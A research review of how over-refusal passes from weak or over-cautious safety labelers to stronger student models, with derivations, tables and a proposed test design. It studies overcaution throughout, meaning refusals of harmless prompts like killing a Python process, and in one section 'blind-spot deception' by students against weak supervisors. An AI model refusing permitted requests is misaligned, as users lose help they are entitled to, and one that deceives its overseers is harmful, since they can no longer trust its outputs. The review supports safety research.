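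Lyu and Rahmani (2026) show in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that the final refusal rate can be misleading. They trained Google's Gemma-4-12B on 443 pairs of replies, using two sets of labels for which reply in each pair was better. For one set, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the replies directly. For the other, it only answered fixed questions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and handwritten rules turned its answers into a preference. The two sets disagreed on 93 pairs.

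The researchers trained five students on each set. Those trained on the direct judgments refused an average of 45.6% of OR-Bench's hard benign prompts, while those trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5%. Both groups refused harmful prompts at almost the same rate (84.8% and 85.0%). Changing only the labels therefore changed over-refusal by about five percentage points, which testing on harmful prompts alone would not have revealed.

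But Gemma had already refused 45.2% of the benign prompts before this training, so the direct judgments made no detectable difference to the final rate of 45.6%. Without the earlier figure, someone might have blamed them for the refusals. The rule-based labels led to a lower rate by reducing refusals that were already there. These rates come from matching phrases in the first 400 characters of each reply, so the comparison between label sets is more reliable than the absolute figures.

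This experiment is a good template for a direct test of inheritance, but it did not test inheritance directly because the labeler was larger than the student, neither label set was deliberately over-cautious, and no student learned from labels known to be correct.

A prompt's format can affect which of two models is more cautious. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes an experiment in distillation, which trains a student to match a teacher model's output probabilities. With one prompt template, a Gemma 3 student refused 10% of benign requests before training, and its teacher refused 32%. Matching the teacher would have made the student more cautious, so the researchers switched to a template under which the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%. This was sensible for their purpose, but it left out the case of an over-cautious teacher.

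*SafeSteer* (2026) used an extremely cautious teacher, a model steered toward refusal. It refused nearly all of 805 harmless everyday instructions. The student didn't over-refuse them, and neither did the model it started from, so the inheritance rate on these instructions was low. However, this teacher refused regardless of the request, whereas an over-cautious labeler passes most benign prompts and flags particular kinds. The instructions also weren't borderline, so the result doesn't show whether a student would inherit the more selective pattern.

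### Safety scores that merge the two errors

Some experiments on weak safety supervision report only a combined score. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), Ye, Xiao and Hui trained GPT-2 medium on labels from GPT-2 small, using a safety dataset of 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. They describe the safety score as accuracy in identifying unsafe prompts. It was 0.725 for the labeler, 0.750 for the student and 0.863 for the ceiling model, so the student recovered 18% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.18).

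The student improved slightly, but the scores don't show which errors it corrected. If the score is ordinary accuracy and the test has the same mix of prompts as the full dataset, with 56% unsafe, the student could have gained 2.5 points by catching 10 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than its labeler and wrongly flagging 7 points more of the safe ones. Its PGR would then be positive even though it was more over-cautious.

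The safe prompts were also too easy to be a good test of over-refusal. The existing datasets had too few safe prompts, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts". Their examples include questions about the World Bank, hydrogen fuel cells and the cultural significance of music festivals. Even a keyword labeler that flagged every mention of "kill" would probably mark nearly all of these prompts safe.

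The paper's one example of a shared safety error is a missed harm. The prompt asks how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos. The labeler expresses gratitude for its parents, and the student says it has fought for everything itself. Neither reply answers the question, and only the ceiling model refuses. Whether this prompt should count as unsafe depends on the policy.

PGR can also fall while the student improves. When Ye and colleagues combined the votes of several labelers, the student's score rose from 0.750 to 0.754, but the labelers' score rose by more, from 0.725 to 0.731. PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174.

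They also measured the average toxicity of the text the models generated, where lower is better. The labeler scored 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200. The printed PGR of 0.373 is the share of the gap that remained; the paper's formula gives 0.037/0.059, or about 0.63. Toxicity scores don't measure over-refusal, since a polite refusal to answer a harmless question is rarely toxic.

Testing on borderline prompts doesn't help distinguish inherited, corrected and amplified errors if a study reports only average scores. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1–2 billion parameters using automatic evaluators of safety and helpfulness, giving safety 99% of the weight. Their test sets include XSTest's 250 safe questions, but they report helpfulness scores instead of refusal rates. On two other sets of safe prompts, helpfulness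 fell by 4.1% relative to the starting models. A few outright refusals or many slightly worse answers could explain that drop.

### Errors that both models make with confidence

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (April 2026), Osooli, Batool and colleagues looked at individual errors. Their two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, contain pairs of chatbot replies, with labels showing which reply people preferred. From each dataset they took 5,000 pairs to train a labeler (Llama-3.2-3B), another 5,000 for it to relabel as training data for the student (Llama-3.1-8B), and 5,000 for testing. They trained each model either by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning with a reward model, which gave four pipelines for each dataset.

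They calculated a model's confidence in the reply that humans preferred from the average log-probability per token that it gave each reply:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(rejected − preferred))

A confidence of 0.5 means that the model rates both replies equally, and anything lower means it rates the wrong reply higher. Osooli and colleagues mainly measure the share of the student's errors in which the student's confidence is below 0.25 but the labeler's is between 0.25 and 0.75. They call this pattern, in which the student is confidently wrong where the labeler was unsure, "blind-spot deception", though they note that it isn't proof of strategic intent.

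Their main finding is that this share was highest where the student's confidence varied most when they repeated the labeler's relabeling. The rank correlation across the eight combinations of pipeline and dataset was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme one. They call the result exploratory because there were so few combinations. The students also chose the wrong reply in 47–56% of the test pairs, about as often as random guessing would, so it's unclear whether the pattern would hold for a student that had learned the task well.

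For over-cautious labels, the larger problem is that the measure leaves out false flags the student confidently copies from a confident labeler. Hu's comparison showed that an over-cautious labeler can be very confident in its false flags. Copying one of these flags doesn't count as a blind-spot error, because the labeler wasn't unsure. It still counts toward the student's total errors, so it lowers the share that are in blind spots. If 20 of a student's 100 errors are in blind spots, the measure is 20%. If the student then copies another 100 confident mistakes, the measure falls to 10%.

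Osooli and colleagues also report a broader measure that also counts errors in which both models are confidently wrong. Subtracting the main measure from the broader one gives the share of these errors. The table shows both shares as percentages of the student's errors.

| Labeler's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF: labeler unsure | PKU-SafeRLHF: labeler confidently wrong | HH-RLHF: labeler unsure | HH-RLHF: labeler confidently wrong |
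|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuning → reinforcement | 1.9 | 2.6 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| Reinforcement → fine-tuning | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement → reinforcement | 45.7 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 22.7 |

In six of the eight cases, confident errors shared by both models outnumber the blind-spot errors. On HH-RLHF, a developer who wanted few blind-spot errors would choose reinforcement learning for both models over a fine-tuned labeler with a reinforcement-trained student, but that choice would triple the share of confident shared errors. There was no student trained on correct labels for comparison, so even these shared errors may not be inherited. The figures also don't show how many errors favored a refusal over a good answer.

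Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) did include that comparison in the harmlessness experiments in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. They took the test pairs that a student got right after training on correct labels but wrong after training on weak ones. They then measured the share of these pairs for which the model trained on correct labels was at least 75% confident in the right reply and the labeler was less than 75% confident. This share generally grew with the gap in capability between labeler and student.

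Researchers who considered whether stronger students were deceiving their labelers acknowledged that they couldn't rule out wrong labels as the cause of the apparent deception. Their category combines pairs that the labeler got right but was unsure about with pairs that it got wrong, sometimes confidently. Splitting the category at 50% confidence in the correct answer, where the labeler's verdict changes, would separate student errors on correctly labeled pairs from errors that may have been copied from wrong labels.

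### A direct test

A direct test of inheritance from an over-cautious labeler could combine parts of these experiments.

1. **Prompts.** Collect harmful, everyday benign and borderline benign prompts with trusted labels, and set some aside for testing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) offers a useful method for the borderline ones, which combines dangerous-sounding words with harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive games, "morphine" in academic chemistry and "liquidate assets" in venture capital. Researchers could leave some words and contexts out of training to see how far the student's caution extends.
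2. **Labelers.** Train a small classifier on correct labels, then lower its threshold until it flags, say, 60% of borderline prompts. Build a second labeler that also flags prompts containing certain keywords, and adjust it to produce the same number of false flags. As a control, create a third set of labels with that many false flags placed at random on benign prompts. Keep the miss rate the same in all three.
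3. **Students.** Train copies of one large model on each set of labels and another copy on correct labels, with the same prompts and several random seeds. Repeat this with a copy of the small model to see whether capability makes a difference. Use a model without earlier safety training if possible, and record its refusals before training either way.
4. **Measurements.** Calculate the inheritance rate, new-error rate and amplification ratio on the test prompts, both overall and for each kind of prompt. Doing the same on the training prompts would show whether a student has memorized individual labels or learned a rule that it applies to new prompts. Report miss rates too, and compare classifiers at thresholds that give them equal miss rates.

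The first round could use classifiers as students, since they take little compute to train and are easy to score. A second round could train chatbots on written refusals or rewards, and the results may differ. People or capable judge models should score the chatbots' replies instead of phrase matching.

Suppose a student trained on the keyword labels refuses 70% of the test prompts that its labeler wrongly flagged, while a student trained on correct labels refuses 15% of them. The cautious labels then account for the 55-point difference. If the student trained on random false flags also refuses 15%, the keyword pattern caused the difference, not the greater number of refusals in the training data.

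The test needs a fairly large set of borderline prompts, because only those that the labeler wrongly flags count toward the inheritance rate. If a labeler flags 60% of XSTest's safe questions, 150 would count, and an inheritance rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The version of OR-Bench's hard subset that Lyu and Rahmani used has 1,319 prompts, so at the same flag rate about 790 would count and the margin would fall to about 3.5 points.

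## Random errors and keyword-triggered errors

Two labelers with the same false-positive rate can produce very different student models. A hurried rater might flag one harmless prompt in twelve by accident, while a classifier flags one in twelve because of words like "kill". The student can't learn the rater's slips as a rule because nothing in the prompts predicts them, but it can easily learn to refuse prompts that contain "kill". How much of the labeler's caution the student keeps also depends on how long it trains and what it learned beforehand.

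### From 60% to 100%

The labeler in the worked example flagged 600 of 1,000 borderline benign prompts. Suppose its student recognizes these prompts as a distinct kind but can't predict which of them the labeler flagged. It then gives them all the same score p, its estimate of the probability that the label is "harmful". Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which charges the student −log p for each flagged prompt and −log(1 − p) for each unflagged one. If the labeler flagged a share q of the group, the average loss is:

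L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which is when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), or p = q. The score that minimizes the student's loss on a borderline prompt is therefore 0.6, the share of those prompts that the labeler flagged. The same reasoning gives its scores for the other prompts, and the table shows what it refuses at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Prompts | Labeler flags | Student's score | Student refuses |
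|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 harmful | 1,800 | 0.90 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 borderline benign | 600 | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 7,000 other benign | 70 | 0.01 | 0 |

The student drops all 70 false flags on everyday prompts and catches every harmful prompt. But it refuses every borderline prompt, including the 400 that the labeler passed, so its false-positive rate is 12.5%, compared with the labeler's 8.4%. The amplification ratio is about 1.5.

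Because of the cut-off, the student refuses every prompt in a group if the labeler flagged a majority of them, and otherwise refuses none. If the labeler had flagged 40% of borderline prompts, the student would have scored them at 0.4 and refused none of them. It would also have refused no benign prompts if the labeler had made the same 670 false flags at random across all 8,000, because each prompt would then have scored about 0.08.

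### What the result depends on

This is a derivation, not a measurement, and it rests on several assumptions.

The student has to tell borderline prompts from harmful ones. If it can't, it treats all 3,000 prompts as one group and refuses them all, since the labeler flagged 2,400 of them. Better labels wouldn't help such a student, because even a labeler that passed every borderline prompt would have flagged 1,800 of the 3,000, or 60%.

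The student must also be unable to predict the individual flags. It learns the majority label within each kind of prompt that it can recognize. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 borderline prompts contain a violent verb, and that the labeler flags 450 of these and 150 of the others. A student that notices the verb refuses all 500 prompts that contain it and answers the rest, so it makes 100 fewer false refusals than the labeler. Keywords can also increase false refusals. If a milder labeler flagged 350 of the prompts with the verb and 50 of the others, only 40% overall, its student would still refuse all 500 prompts with the verb, 100 more than the labeler flagged.

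The derivation uses yes-or-no labels, but a student trained on the labeler's probabilities learns their average. If the labeler gave its 600 flagged prompts an average of 0.6 and the other 400 an average of 0.1, the student would score all of them at 0.4 and refuse none. Training on probabilities won't help with a labeler like the Llama model in Hu's comparison, which was nearly 90% confident on average when it judged benign items.

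A developer could also move the cut-off to 0.75, where the student in the table would refuse every harmful prompt and no benign ones, because it ranks the groups correctly. But a chatbot trained on written replies has no cut-off. If it always gives its most likely reply, it refuses every borderline prompt. If it samples replies according to their probability, it refuses each one about 60% of the time, which matches the labeler's rate but spreads the refusals over all 1,000 prompts.

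Finally, the student has to fit the average label of each group. A student that trains long enough to memorize its data will reproduce the 600 individual flags on the training prompts, while one trained only briefly may still classify those prompts as harmless, as it correctly did earlier. Most of the experimental evidence concerns training lengths between these extremes.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

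The best evidence that the type of error matters comes from an appendix in which Burns and colleagues constructed the labelers' mistakes themselves. One experiment used SciQ, a dataset of science questions with proposed answers, where the task is to say whether the answer is correct. The labelers and students were linear probes, simple classifiers that run on the internal features of a larger model, here a mid-sized relative of GPT-4. Each labeler used only the first k features, and its student used those and more, so the student could in principle copy the labeler exactly. The researchers trained the labelers on 10,000 examples and the students on labels for another 13,000.

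With these fully imitable errors, the students did little better than their labelers. They agreed with the labelers much more often than the labelers were right, which is only possible if they copied mistakes. For instance, if a labeler is right 80% of the time and its student agrees with it 90% of the time, the student must have copied at least half of the wrong labels. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data was limited and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.

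Burns and colleagues then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the labelers had been. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

A mixed version of the experiment added various amounts of random noise to the labels of a probe with 300 features. The students ended up about as accurate as the probe had been before the noise was added, so they filtered out the random errors but corrected few of the probe's own mistakes. A real safety labeler probably makes both kinds of mistake. If refusals work the same way, a student trained on its labels would avoid most of the random errors but still refuse harmless requests because they contain the word "kill". The student would be more accurate than its labels, and a developer could easily conclude that the over-refusal had been fixed.

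The other experiment used several ordinary language datasets. For each one, the researchers made sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model but with the errors on different examples. The right-hand column below gives the nearest equivalent among cautious safety labels. These equivalents are inferences, since none of the datasets involved refusals.

| Labels flipped | Nearest equivalent in safety labeling |
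|---|---|
| Random examples | Slips by a hurried rater |
| Longest or shortest examples | Flags triggered by a surface feature, such as a keyword |
| Examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident | Flags on ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how malware persists |
| Examples that this model got right with the most confidence | Flags on prompts that a capable model knows are harmless, such as "kill a Python process" |

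Results varied widely between these sets despite their equal accuracy, and the students learned the errors at different speeds. When the labels came from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then began to copy that model's errors. When the errors fell on the longest examples, students began copying them much sooner. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

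Reliance on a keyword may be even harder to unlearn than reliance on length. The length of a SciQ question is presumably a weak predictor of whether the proposed answer is right, but "kill" is more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. A student that relies on the word therefore gets many harmful prompts right, and training pushes it less toward a better rule.

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which they added the weak label to each prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A keyword that always triggers a flag reveals the label in much the same way, though the student has to learn the connection first.

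Adding noise doesn't seem to solve the problem. When the researchers added random errors to a weak model's labels, students copied the labels less closely, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate.

The consistency of errors also matters when a model learns to generate text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on small language models trained on a mixture of correct and false answers. When the false answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct answer and 41% to all possible errors combined. When the false answers all followed one rule, a much smaller model assigned 48% to the correct answer. In pairwise comparisons, that smaller model preferred the correct answer 47% of the time with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. The correct answer's total share of the probability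 didn't rise, so adding rules made each wrong answer less likely without making errors less likely overall. This is a concern for chatbots trained on written refusals, because refusals tend to be worded alike. Even if prompts are falsely flagged at random, a chatbot could learn a consistent wrong reply, although the flags would not teach it which prompts to refuse.

### Correction from similar prompts

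A student can correct a wrong label if it has learned the right label for similar examples. Lang and colleagues used a labeler that judged film reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible". They proved that this kind of correction is guaranteed under three conditions. The labeler must be wrong about less than half of each class. The student must be robust, meaning it usually gives an example the same label as its neighbors, such as paraphrases. And the wrongly labeled examples must have enough correctly labeled neighbors, a property the paper calls expansion.

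Expansion has a strength, c. Suppose the student is right about a share u of the correctly labeled examples, where u is not too small. Then more than c × u of the wrongly labeled examples have a neighbor among them, and a robust student is right about those as well. For a perfectly robust student that fits the labels reasonably well, the theorem gives this limit:

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

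Here α is the labeler's error rate in the class, and d is the share of labels with which the student disagrees. If c is 0, the limit is d + α, because every disagreement could be a new mistake. A larger c lowers the limit, because more of the disagreements must be corrections. A student that corrected every wrong label and changed nothing else would have d = α, and the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if c were above two thirds. In the film experiment, c exceeded two thirds only for negative reviews, the class in which the student did correct errors.

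These conditions fail when a keyword leads the labeler to mislabel most of a cluster of prompts. For example, if the labeler flags nearly all harmless questions about killing processes, threads and background jobs, the closest neighbors of a wrongly flagged question are mostly other wrongly flagged questions, so c is low. The error rate can also be too high. In the worked example, the labeler flags only 8.4% of benign prompts overall, well under half. But the theorem is meant to apply to any group of examples that share a true label, and the labeler mislabels 60% of the borderline group. When most of a group is mislabeled, treating neighbors alike spreads the error instead of correcting it, which is why the student refused the 400 prompts that its labeler had passed.

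Keyword errors can sometimes be corrected, since the film labeler was itself a keyword rule. Lang and colleagues found neighbors for its mistakes by having a language model paraphrase reviews without using either keyword. Questions about how to "stop" a Python process could likewise serve as neighbors for the "kill" version, if the labeler doesn't flag them and the student treats the two versions as nearly identical.

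Whether the two versions are neighbors depends on how the student represents text. Lang and colleagues describe a student that only counts words. It could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match every label and learn nothing beyond the rule. Their actual student used a pretrained representation in which paraphrases lie close together, and it couldn't fit all the labeler's mistakes. A large language model represents meaning much better than a word counter does, but it also represents the word "kill", so it can learn either the rule or the meaning.

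### Errors the student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out exactly which errors survive for a simple kind of student, one that finds the best linear fit to its labels from a fixed set of features. The labeler's error splits into a part that those features can express and a part that they can't. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second:

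student's error = A + (size of the part it can express)²

A is the error that the student would make if it were trained on correct labels. In one example, two groups of labelers both have an average squared error of 5, but their students' errors are 3 and 6. The only difference is whether the labelers' largest errors lie in a direction that the student can express.

Random flags are almost impossible to express as a function of the prompt, whereas keyword-triggered flags are among the easiest. Applied to refusals, the formula therefore predicts that a student would learn the keyword-triggered refusals in its labels but not the random ones. The formula assumes unlimited data and a student that fits the labels as closely as it can, so its prediction is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a briefly fine-tuned chatbot.

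More labels from the same biased source don't remove such errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within its own framework, that ordinary training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers.

The mix of prompts also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied labelers that rely on misleading cues. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a labeler that rarely sees the unusual combinations can confuse the animal with its background. In their regression model, a student with enough labels always improves on its labeler if unusual cases are equally common in the labeler's training data and in the data it labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may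 fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image benchmarks and other classification tasks supported these results.

For safety labels, the unusual cases would be harmless prompts with violent words. A guard model's training data may contain few of these, while the prompts it later labels include many, such as programmers' questions about how to kill a process. The theory suggests that this mismatch could cancel out the advantage of a stronger student. A developer could reduce the mismatch by training the labeler on prompts similar to those it will label, though no one seems to have tested this for refusals.

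### Too much training, too many labels

A strong student may begin by answering harmless prompts correctly and learn the labeler's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues saw this pattern when the student was much more capable than its labeler. The student's accuracy on correct test labels often rose at first, then fell well before it had finished one pass through the training data. It was learning the labeler's general pattern of mistakes rather than memorizing repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting, because it had seen each example at most once.

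Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT reward models and 15 points for language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct labels, so the researchers call it cheating. On language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels recovered only about a third of the possible gain. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions also reduced overfitting to the weak labels.

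*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to safety training. The researchers trained larger models on small models' labels for CAI-Harmless, a dataset of preferred and rejected replies intended to teach harmlessness. With more epochs, the larger models' accuracy fell toward that of their labelers. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, eventually did worse than GPT-2-Base, the smallest, which had labeled its data and was 90.95% accurate.

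Yao and colleagues also proved that a student's error can differ from its labeler's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that matches its labeler perfectly therefore can't be better than it, even though training rewards matching the labels. A similar limit applies to calibration, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident labeler should also be overconfident. The accuracy figures combine false refusals with missed harms, so they don't show whether longer training made the students more cautious.

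Two theoretical papers describe the same trade-off in simpler models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a labeler and student that use the same kind of linear regression. The student does better only if the number of labels is within a certain range, because it learns too little about the task from too few labels and also learns the labeler's noise from too many. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) examines when to stop training a wider network on a narrower network's labels. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the labeler's, so reducing the labeler's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. With other stopping times or more complicated tasks, the gain can be smaller or disappear.

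Neither model includes an over-cautious labeler, whose errors mostly go in one direction. With such a labeler, stopping training early helps only if the student learns to refuse bomb-making requests before it learns to refuse questions about bath bombs. Burns and colleagues' results on the longest examples suggest that a student can learn a simple cue early, in which case there may be no good time to stop.

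### What pretraining changes

The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who already knows the language can skip over the typos because they fit no rule of grammar. The comparison works for random errors, but a false flag on "kill" is more like a mistake repeated in every chapter, which only a reader who already knows something about the subject will notice.

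EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, offers a similar explanation in terms of prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the labeler's crude rules than for the truth, since those rules produced them. But pretraining gives the student a stronger prior for the truth than for the crude rules. With a moderate amount of training, this prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels. As the student sees more labels, that evidence grows stronger relative to the prior, which fits the overfitting results.

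The group replicated the basic finding with Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the labeler. The student beat its labeler on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. The group then tried to rely more on the student's prior by having the student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The group also tried removing the examples whose labels conflicted most strongly with the predictions of a probe of the student's internal features, but this did worse than ordinary training.

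These results provide little evidence about false refusals, partly because EleutherAI scored its models by ROC AUC, which measures how well they rank examples. The student in the worked example would get a perfect score because it rates every harmful prompt above every benign one, but it would still refuse all 1,000 borderline prompts at a cut-off of 0.5. EleutherAI also concluded that developers need a trusted validation set to check how a student has generalized. Li and Cai prove a version of this for their linear students. They construct two situations in which the inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical, but the student does better than its labeler in one and worse in the other. A developer can't tell which situation applies without some correct labels.

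*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much pretraining a student needs to beat its labeler. The researchers took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining. They trained each to pick the more harmless or the more helpful of two replies, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Early snapshots, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the labeler. Later ones did better, until performance leveled off and fluctuated. On the Pythia harmlessness task, about 90% of the variation in students' results was associated with how easily a linear probe could read the right answer from the snapshot's internal features.

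Their theory explains the plateau. If pretraining has brought the student close enough to the right answer, training on weak labels brings it closer, but only up to a point. The upper bound on its remaining squared distance from the right answer includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ measures the labeler's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly the task itself pulls the student toward the right answer. Doubling the bias quadruples this term, and if the bias is too large relative to μ, the guarantee no longer holds. In simulations, students trained for too long slowly drifted back toward the labeler's level.

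For refusals, this suggests that a student can overcome moderate caution in its labels on topics it learned well in pretraining, such as Python processes. It will probably do worse on topics where its concept of what is harmless is vague, or where the labeler is extremely cautious. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the labelers were ordinary small models and their errors weren't mainly false flags.

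Larger students copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger models had more capacity to imitate and the researchers hadn't stopped training early. They suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from limited data.

Even when a strong model copies errors from weak labels, it may still represent the correct answers internally. On a set of language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels was 72% accurate on the original strong model and 78% accurate after that model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal features, even though its outputs still reflected some of the labels' errors. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a process may likewise still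 represent the request as harmless.

But Burns and colleagues warn that larger students may not stay this resistant. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, and could learn to give a human supervisor's verdict instead of their own. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* predicts that a sufficiently strong student with enough labels will mimic its teacher, and will do so sooner if its pretraining data already contains the teacher's output.

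Over-cautious refusals may already meet that condition, because recent pretraining data contains many chatbot refusals. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors comes from experiments with labelers whose mistakes were much harder to predict than these refusals.

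## How refusal spreads to similar harmless prompts

A student can over-refuse even when every label in its training data is correct. If the data pairs "How do I kill a person?" with a refusal, the student may also refuse other questions that begin "How do I kill", such as "How do I kill a Python process?" No labeler flagged the Python question, so the student overgeneralized from a correct refusal rather than copying a labeling error.

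Several research teams studied this spread in 2026 by training students on correct labels. They wanted to explain or reduce over-refusal in general, not study weak labelers.

### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the cause of over-refusal in the harmless parts of harmful prompts. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product as if they were real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the prompt also involves making a video, endorsing a product and the phrase "Can you help me". When the student is trained to refuse the prompt, each of these harmless parts can become a cue for refusal, or "refusal trigger".

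The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the triggers. It listed the harmless events in each harmful prompt, then rewrote the prompt with as few changes as possible so that only harmless content remained. They sent the rewritten prompt back to GPT-4o as an ordinary request and repeated the extraction if the model refused. For example, GPT-4o turned a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office into one about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

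The test of how far refusal spreads used GPT-4o to reword each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The table shows how often Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses, refused these prompts before and after fine-tuning on refusals.

| Test prompt | Filing-cabinet example | Before (%) | After, harmful prompts only (%) | After, benign prompts mixed in (%) |
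|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely" | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Level 1 | The same request in other words | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| Level 2 | The same request without "legally" | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Level 3 | "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment" | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

A student that sees only harmful prompts can fit its data by refusing everything. This one nearly did, so the 100% refusal rate is weak evidence for triggers. The last column is more informative because the benign examples had four times the weight of the harmful ones, so refusing everything no longer fit the data. The student still refused 71% of the triggers, but only 45% of the most distant versions.

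Llama 2's refusal rate fell similarly, from 67% on the triggers to 32% on the most distant versions. Part of that difference existed before fine-tuning, when the model refused 22% of the triggers and 3% of the most distant versions. Fine-tuning therefore added about 45 percentage points for the triggers and 29 for the most distant versions.

Xue and colleagues also compared prompts by the model's internal representations of them. Among ordinary questions from the Koala chat dataset, those that the fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were closer to their nearest triggers than those it answered. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can refuse a prompt because its representation is close to that of a training prompt, even if the two share no obvious keyword.

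### Why refusal carries over

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread by how fine-tuning works. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and every prompt uses those same parameters, so a step that makes one refusal more likely affects other prompts too. Let z(x) be the model's refusal score for a prompt x, and let g(x) be the gradient of that score, a list of how strongly it depends on each parameter. A step toward refusing x moves the parameters in the direction of g(x). In simplified form, its effect on another prompt x′ is:

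change in z(x′) ≈ step size × (g(x′) · g(x))

The dot product is large when the model's replies to the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. Lu and colleagues apply a fuller version of this formula to the reply's first token (a word or part of one), which largely determines whether the model refuses.

Researchers measured the overlap between 25 harmful and 25 safe questions from XSTest, along with 25 ordinary instructions. The harmful and safe questions overlapped strongly, and the overlap hardly changed during safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals therefore didn't teach the model to treat the two kinds of question differently.

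Counting only refusals misses some of the spread. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and tracked the total probability of a list of refusal phrases. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The model would usually still answer, but it now had a real chance of refusing a question that didn't resemble a dangerous one.

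For example, suppose the gradients for "kill a person" and "kill a Python process" have equal length and an overlap of 0.8. A step that raises the harmful question's refusal score by 1 then raises the Python question's by 0.8. If the data also contains the Python question with a helpful answer, an equal step on that example lowers the Python question's score by 1 and the harmful question's by 0.8. After both steps, the harmful question's score is up by 0.2 and the Python question's is down by 0.2. The student has begun to separate the two, but the benign example has cancelled most of the harmful question's increase.

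### Matched benign examples

To remedy this, Xue and colleagues added the triggers to the training data, paired with answers. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The table gives the results for Llama3-Uncensored.

| Test set | Before safety training (%) | With generic examples (%) | With matched examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompts refused** | | | |
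| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| JailbreakBench, benign part | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| Koala (ordinary chat) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| **Harmful requests that succeeded** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

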